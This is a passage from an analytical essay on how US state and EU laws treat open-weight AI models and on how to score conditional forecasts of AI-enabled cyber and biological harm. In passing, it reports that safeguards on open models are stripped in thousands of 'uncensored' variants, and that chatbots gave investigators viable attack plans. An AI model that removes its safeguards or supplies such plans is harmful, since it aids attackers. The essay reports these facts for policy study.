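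Read literally, the final wording counts a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that worried critics most. This looks like a drafting mistake. Either way, the developer's tests still had to consider what people could do by modifying the model after training.

The amendments dealt with the shutdown objection. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the shutdown duty covered even models outside their developer's control. The final text limits the duty to training runs and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a company that published weights would have had to be able to shut down only its own copies. The change also removed the basis for Li's fear that a developer might delete a model other people had built on.

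In *Lies and deception*, Lovely criticised Andreessen Horowitz for continuing to use the kill switch argument in its campaign after Wiener had clarified the point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction to Li's article in *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

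Other changes reduced developers' liability. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a summary for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" as the first draft required. Legislators also removed the criminal penalties for perjury, which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked at length.

The main remaining objection was to the ban on making a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, and other harms of similar severity. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the state could seek damages and a penalty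 of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations.

Mark Lemley, a law professor, thought compliance would still be a significant burden for open developers after the amendments (*Stanford Law School's Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*). That seems right. Since anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them. This would have been easy for a weak model, but if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would probably have had to keep the weights private.

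Supporters of the bill regarded that as its purpose. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, the release should have been stopped. Understanding AI replied that people can fill trucks with fertiliser and turn them into bombs, but nobody would ban trucks for that reason. It was unclear whether the bill would let a company defend a release by pointing to the good its model had done.

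The critics had a fair point about trucks, but they seldom mentioned two exclusions in the final text. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or harm to which the model had not materially contributed. These exclusions come close to the marginal risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed that February, in a paper that Lofgren cited against the bill.

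Lofgren's forecast therefore fits the first drafts better than the final one. The final bill could have stopped some releases, especially of very large models with dangerous abilities, but companies could have kept publishing smaller models without any new duties. Understanding AI predicted more cautiously that if training costs rose above $100 million, but not too fast, the bill could split the market into strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

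Kohler lists Google and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, though both sold closed models and should have gained if the bill favoured such models. Anthropic, which also sold closed models, gave it measured support.

### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention open source. If accepted, his second objection would call for a law covering more models, including more of the open ones.

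The forecast that SB 1047 would end or greatly reduce open release is untested, because the bill never took effect.

### What became law in the United States

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), most of it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing weights. Its threshold is again 10^26 operations, but without the $100 million condition.

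A developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to publish a report.

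None of these duties depends on controlling the model after release. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or ban the release of models above some level of risk, and it doesn't make developers pay for what other people do with modified copies. Someone who fine-tunes a published model becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10^26 operations themselves. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

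New York came closer to a release ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). SB 1047 had almost the same test. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* pointed out that the law left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" open, which was also the main uncertainty in California.

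Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the act with California's law and removed the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, lists the remaining differences. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the programme. A company could not lawfully release a large open-weight model in New York without registering, but an open developer can complete the paperwork as easily as a closed one.

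Illinois added a heavier duty when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law requires large developers to pay for independent audits every year, as SB 1047 would have done. The whistleblower protections and a duty to file disclosures with the state start on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits may be harder for open developers if auditors ask how a company responds to misuse that it can't see.

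MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three state laws as nearly identical, so the Illinois law probably treats open weights the same way California's does.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of large open-weight developers | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Tests, safeguards, yearly audits, shutdown of copies they control | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
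| EU AI Act | Model duties since August 2025 | Copyright policy and training data summary, plus risk controls for the largest models | Yes, in serious cases |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much as in California, plus registration | Only if the developer hasn't registered |
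| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much as in California, plus yearly audits | Apparently not |

### Europe

Forecasters had made similar predictions about the EU. In August 2022 Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned that a draft of the AI Act would expose developers of open general-purpose models to legal liability. He thought this could discourage open development and give large technology companies more power over AI.

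Legislators partly met that objection. Under the final Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies over them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

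The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, is well over the Act's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest current law comes to the shutdown duty that critics attacked in California. A company could stop offering the weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission does not appear to have used the power against an open-weight model.

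European users have nevertheless gone without some models. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited this as a sign of what might happen in California. Meta's later licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models.

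The AI Act probably wasn't the main cause in Meta's case. When Meta made its decision, the Act's duties on models were still a year away, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was mostly about using people's posts as training data, which data protection law covers. Andreessen Horowitz also gave Apple as an example, but the article it cited attributed Apple's delay to the EU's "big tech law", a competition law, and the delay affected features of Apple's closed products.

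The forecast about Europe partly came true. Some companies withheld open models from the EU and blamed regulation, but the AI Act did not end open release there. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, four months after the duties began.

### Releases since the laws took effect

The best American evidence comes from 2026, the first year of SB 53, when Poolside, NVIDIA, Meta and Amazon all released open weights. The last three each have far more than $500 million in revenue, and NVIDIA and Meta are based in California, so state officials could easily take them to court. Chinese developers released Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the second half of the year.

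This is good evidence that SB 53 did not end open release. It is weaker evidence that the law had no effect, because it isn't clear which of these models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and companies don't usually announce the models they decide not to publish.

SB 53 probably had little influence on Meta's decisions about open release. The company released the first Muse Spark with closed weights in April 2026 and a later version with open weights in October. The law was in force on both dates, so it can't explain the change, and commercial strategy is a better explanation.

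Releases probably continued mainly because the laws were mild. Critics of SB 1047 thought companies would stop publishing weights for fear of being liable for other people's modifications or unable to shut down other people's copies. SB 53 creates neither problem. Its passage therefore did not test Lofgren's forecast, and the companies' behaviour since then is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

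Many open developers are also hard for American states to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's then-latest models fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developers whose models are accessible in the state, wherever they are based. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Hangzhou company with no American office or assets. If a strict law had driven American developers out of open release, Chinese developers would probably have continued.

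### The export order of June 2026

The US government has forced a company to withdraw leading models, but they were closed. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and from Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* calls this the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic could not practically check the nationality of every user of a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide until the beginning of July.

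Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government, and that the precedent could halt new releases by every leading developer. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.ai had launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. It cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose by a third.

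The Next Web noted that Anthropic was using a familiar argument for open weights, that a restriction takes a capability away from people who obey the rules while others keep it. Anthropic could reply that it wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, not to publish the weights.

Openness advocates had expected government action to fall hardest on open models, but this order fell on closed ones, and a company that had already downloaded an open model lost nothing. The same kind of order could still stop an open release more completely than SB 1047 would have. Publishers can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads public weights, so a rule that foreign nationals may not have a model would in effect ban publishing its weights. The government would have to issue the order before the release, because it would be useless afterwards.

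### Whether the warnings worked

Openness advocates can answer that the laws are mild because they fought the strict ones, and some evidence supports this. Fortune (2024) credited Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and other investors with a "winning crusade" against SB 1047. Ng thanked many people for its defeat, including Li and LeCun. After critics complained, legislators narrowed the shutdown duty and made liability harder to establish, and New York dropped its release ban before it could take effect.

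Continued open release after the veto doesn't show whether the opponents' forecast was right, because their warnings came before the veto and could plausibly have affected it. Their campaign may have prevented a disaster for open models, or it may have stopped a law that would have affected only a handful of companies. Newsom never mentioned open source in his stated reasons, so they don't help decide between the two.

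The effects of a law are also hard to separate from those of ordinary business decisions. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, openness advocates would surely have blamed it when Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, and many people would have believed them. The divided market that Understanding AI described in 2024, with closed models ahead of open ones, exists today without the law that was supposed to create it. The gap is smaller than the publication warned, though.

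A better test would be a law that makes developers answerable for modified copies of their models, in a state or country where large companies already publish weights. If companies then released open models just below the law's threshold and kept those just above it closed, the law would be the most likely explanation. The existing thresholds may offer a weaker version of this test as more models cross them. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions, which only the legislature can do. To run the test, researchers will need to know how much computing power each model took, which developers often keep secret.

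## Predictions that depend on a capability threshold

Nobody knows whether SB 1047 would have ended open release, because the bill never took effect. Many forecasts about dangerous models are also untested because their conditions haven't been met. They predict that if models reach capability X and developers publish the weights, then Y will follow, so they can't be proved wrong until models reach X.

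### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Some of these predictions are untested because models haven't reached the threshold. Gopal and colleagues' forecast about pandemic agents concerned future models, and no one has shown that any model can yet guide a novice through the whole process of obtaining such an agent. Three years without an AI-made pandemic are therefore not evidence for or against the forecast.

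Other forecasters never defined their threshold. Bengio wanted only licence holders to have models beyond "a critical threshold of competency", but he gave no test for it, so two people who disagreed about whether Kimi K3 had crossed it would have no way to settle the matter.

A threshold can also move after a model reaches it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts did not expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Yet when the institute surveyed a different panel later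 that year, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, and the debate had shifted to whether novices could do the laboratory work by hand. The shift was reasonable because written tests had turned out to be a poor guide to laboratory success. But it would also have given anyone who had promised to support restrictions once a model beat the virologists an easy excuse to break that promise.

Some conditional claims are true almost by definition because the outcome nearly restates the condition. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper about turning catastrophe scenarios into probabilities, quotes a 2024 example from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wrote that if a future model could play the role of an expert in chemical or biological weapons, any individual with access to it "effectively would have access to an expert advisor". The two camps disagree about what would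 happen next, and on that Karnofsky noted only that terrorists have tried to use such weapons before.

Y may be too rare to observe, as with biological attacks, or news of it may come late. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her that they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Anyone who claimed in 2024 that terrorists weren't using AI for more than propaganda would have been relying on a lack of reports, which was not evidence for the claim.

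Open weights make misuse even harder to detect. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk by the MIT computer scientist who led the paper on open problems in open-weight safety, reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" and run them unobserved. Investigators could check the forecast about child abuse imagery because offenders share the images, which are themselves evidence. An attack plan leaves no comparable evidence unless someone carries it out.

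### Conditions on both sides

Openness advocates also made their position conditional. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not openly release a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta specified that it would keep a model inside the company if the model would significantly help to bring about one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, and would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one.

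The word "uniquely" lets the threshold rise over time, because Meta's model is no longer unique if a rival has already published one that can do the same dangerous thing. Moonshot and OpenAI have similarly argued that their releases added little to what was already freely available. Even if each company is sincere about its condition, the condition may never stop a release, because another company may always have released a comparable model first. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, it didn't say that the model had crossed such a threshold.

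Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, gave the most candid version in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024). He wrote that AI might be nothing like the personal computer. Models might become so dangerous that releasing them without government testing would be "wildly irresponsible", or so dangerous that nobody should publish the weights. Meta, or another rich company with shareholders and a reputation to lose, might then publish them anyway. Ball accepted that in such a world something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest remedies. He didn't think he lived in that world, and he thought none of these possibilities was certain to come true.

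Ball promised to update his views if the evidence changed, but he didn't say what evidence would change them. By late 2026, two of the possibilities he had raised looked much closer. GLM-5.3 could turn browser fixes into working attacks, and Z.ai, a company with shareholders and a reputation to protect, published the weights after a two-week review by security partners. Ball could fairly answer that no catastrophe had followed.

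The US government took a similar position. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported on open weights as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, possibly by restricting some weights. The government now collects at least some of that evidence through CAISI, which tests leading open models for dangerous abilities. But no American agency appears to have published the level of ability at which it would act.

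### Whether to wait for evidence

The case for waiting is stronger than its critics usually allow, because some early warnings, such as those about disinformation in the 2024 elections, have been wrong. Ball wrote that "public policy should react to known facts", and that Geoffrey Hinton's word was some evidence but nowhere near enough. When governments restrict open weights, researchers immediately lose the weights they study and businesses lose a cheap alternative. A government that waits can still get several months' notice of a dangerous ability in open models by testing closed models, which usually reach it first.

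The reply is that several months' notice may not be enough, because by the time officials have proof of danger, the weights could already be on thousands of disks. The notice helps only if officials can measure the danger before others copy the model. Testing a model's hacking ability takes days or weeks, well within the usual lag. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes longer than the lag, so for biology, waiting for evidence in practice means waiting until after the release.

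So the NTIA's approach seems defensible for hacking and weak for biology, unless somebody runs the biological trials before publication.

Even in cybersecurity, advance warning only helps people who can act on it. Nobody used the months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to stop Z.ai, and an American agency would have had very little power over a Chinese company anyway. Defenders used the time to look for flaws in their own software, which was probably the better use.

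*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle path between banning and ignoring open weights. It argues that decisions made now could close off safe openness later, when models are more capable and harder to govern, and openness advocates might accept this as a reason to act early. The argument seems right, and it applies to careless releases as well as hasty laws. A disaster traced to a downloaded model would probably lead to rules much harsher than a testing requirement.

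### Putting a date on a cyber threshold

To make a conditional forecast falsifiable, a forecaster needs a defined capability threshold, the date when a closed model first reached it, and an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up.

If the threshold is the ability to build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided, Claude Mythos Preview reached it in April 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which implies that one would reach the same level in October or November 2026. A forecast made in April could have used only AISI's older estimate of six to ten months, which gives a window from October 2026 to February 2027.

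The forecast came true ahead of schedule if "the same level" means building working attacks on well-defended software without a human expert, which GLM-5.3 could do in August. If it means matching Mythos Preview's scores on the same tests, no open model appears to have done so by early December. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models released six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was by Moonshot's own account weaker than closed models that had been public for three months. Under this stricter reading, the forecast missed the November date, but AISI's range extends to February.

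Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from ordinary public releases, so they may be slightly off for a model that a company holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

This exercise sets a date only for the first half of the conditional, when open-weight models gain the ability. The harm needs its own deadline. Since GLM-5.3's weights have been public since August 2026, a restriction advocate could forecast that by the end of August 2027 investigators will publicly trace an attack costing over $1 billion to a downloaded open-weight model. The forecast must specify "downloaded" to exclude attacks that use an open-weight model through its developer's own service, as may have happened in the break-ins at South Korean banks.

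Forecasters could instead use total losses from cybercrime, which are much easier to count than individual attacks are to trace. But a rise in losses would not show whether criminals had used open models, closed models or no models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and members of the public about these losses, and about when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

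On 25 October, two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity, and what would change their minds, in the episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). Few people on either side of the debate ask the second question in public, and the answers would be more useful if they included dates.

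### Forecasting biological risk

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Under that assumption, the median expert put the risk of a large epidemic in 2028 at 1.25%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if two measures were both in place. The most advanced models would be required to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and major economies would legally require companies that manufacture DNA to screen their customers and orders.

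The question tied closed weights to jailbreak protection, so restriction advocates can cite the answers as expert support for closed weights, but not as evidence of how much closed weights would achieve alone. DNA screening works equally well whichever model the attacker used, and openness advocates have no reason to oppose it. It also matters more as time passes, because a rule about future weights doesn't affect those already released.

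The figures are also rough because the experts may not have weighed each condition carefully. The median expert gave a higher risk if AI matched virologists on a written test (1.5%) than if it let half of all amateurs make live influenza (1.25%), even though the second condition is far more alarming. The difference is small enough that it may be noise, but it suggests that the experts were reacting to the idea of more capable AI.

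In August 2025, Active Site asked the institute to predict the result of the novice laboratory trial, which allowed the institute to check some of its forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters predicted what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

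| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel as a whole expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is to begin. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the relative gain from AI. They expected it to increase successes by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double them.

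In the 2025 survey, experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but it happened within months. In the laboratory trial, they expected AI to help novices far more than it did. A reader who knows about only one of these errors may conclude that experts are either complacent or alarmist.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters, now knowing the trial's result and each other's forecasts, again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasts also moved closer together, which shows that the forecasters were listening to one another but not that they were right.

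The institute then asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median risk would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold. The forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill was one obstacle among several, which fits the view that few people want to cause an epidemic.

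If a pandemic would kill 100,000 people, raising its annual probability from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 400 expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher, since some pandemics kill millions. This is the best numerical case for caution about a threshold nobody has yet seen a model cross. But the increase covers AI from every source, and only the risk that open weights add beyond closed models would count against releasing them.

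No plausible run of events will show whether 0.3% or 0.7% was the better estimate. A year without an outbreak has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 99.3% under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.004. It would take about 570 such years in a row to favour it by ten to one. An outbreak would be stronger evidence, but it would favour the higher estimate by only about 2.3 to one. It might also have nothing to do with AI, because the definition includes laboratory accidents.

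The trial forecasts are much easier to check. After learning the 2025 result, the panel's median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both are well below the 25% that would raise the panel's risk estimate to 0.7%. The researchers who reviewed the first trial's notebooks thought a new trial could find more uplift, so the two groups may well disagree about 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat yet, and one of the same size would settle only large disagreements. Among 77 novices, 7% is five or six people and 11% is eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. A result of 25%, or 19 people, would clearly exceed both forecasts.

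### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

On 15 October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and their co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, sketches two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack enabled by AI may happen.

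The predictions are also conditional, because they describe how the attack will happen but not when, so they will stay untested until an attack happens. A single attack could prove some of them wrong, which is not true of most of the 2023 forecasts. Because the predictions were published before any attack, nobody will be able to rewrite them afterwards.

Casper explained the main expectations in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some frontier AI laws also use. An official casualty count or damage estimate would settle whether an event was major. It would be harder to establish that a model "enabled" it. Almost every attacker will soon have asked a chatbot something, so investigators would have to show that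 the model gave help the attacker couldn't easily have found elsewhere, which is again the question of marginal risk.

Casper thinks it is fairly easy to predict which kinds of attack might cause such harm, because companies and government institutes already concentrate on biology, chemistry and hacking. But Juelich reports that on 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American cities, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A bombing planned with a chatbot could easily pass the threshold of 50 deaths, yet it would fall outside the three categories in the predictions.

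The most important prediction for open weights is that the first very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is hard to refute, because if a closed model helps someone kill 50 people, most observers will conclude that its safeguards were poor. Almost any model would therefore confirm the prediction. An attack would clearly refute it only if the attacker had used a closed model whose safeguards were demonstrably good, or a specialised tool such as a protein design program. For the prediction to be easier to refute, "poorly safeguarded" would have to be defined in advance. For example, a closed model could count as well safeguarded if AISI had tested it before the attack and failed to get the dangerous help within a set number of hours.

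Forecasts would be even more useful if they gave separate probabilities for the first attack involving an open-weight model and a closed one. A forecaster who gave 60% to an open-weight model and 40% to a closed one would learn something from the first attack, and so would everyone arguing about open release. The GAO's results are a reason not to set the probability for a closed model too low, since all four chatbots it tested were closed services.

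Whether investigators could identify the model would depend on the kind of attack. After a biological or chemical attack, the police would probably seize the attacker's computer and could find a downloaded model on it. If the attacker used a closed service, the company would have the conversations. After a cyberattack from abroad, there may be no computer to seize, and if the attacker used a downloaded model, the case could remain recorded as an attack with an unknown model, like the mass attack that Google stopped in 2026. Counting only solved cases would therefore tend to overstate the share of attacks that involved closed models. Before any attack happens, forecasters should agree on how to score a case in which nobody can identify the model.
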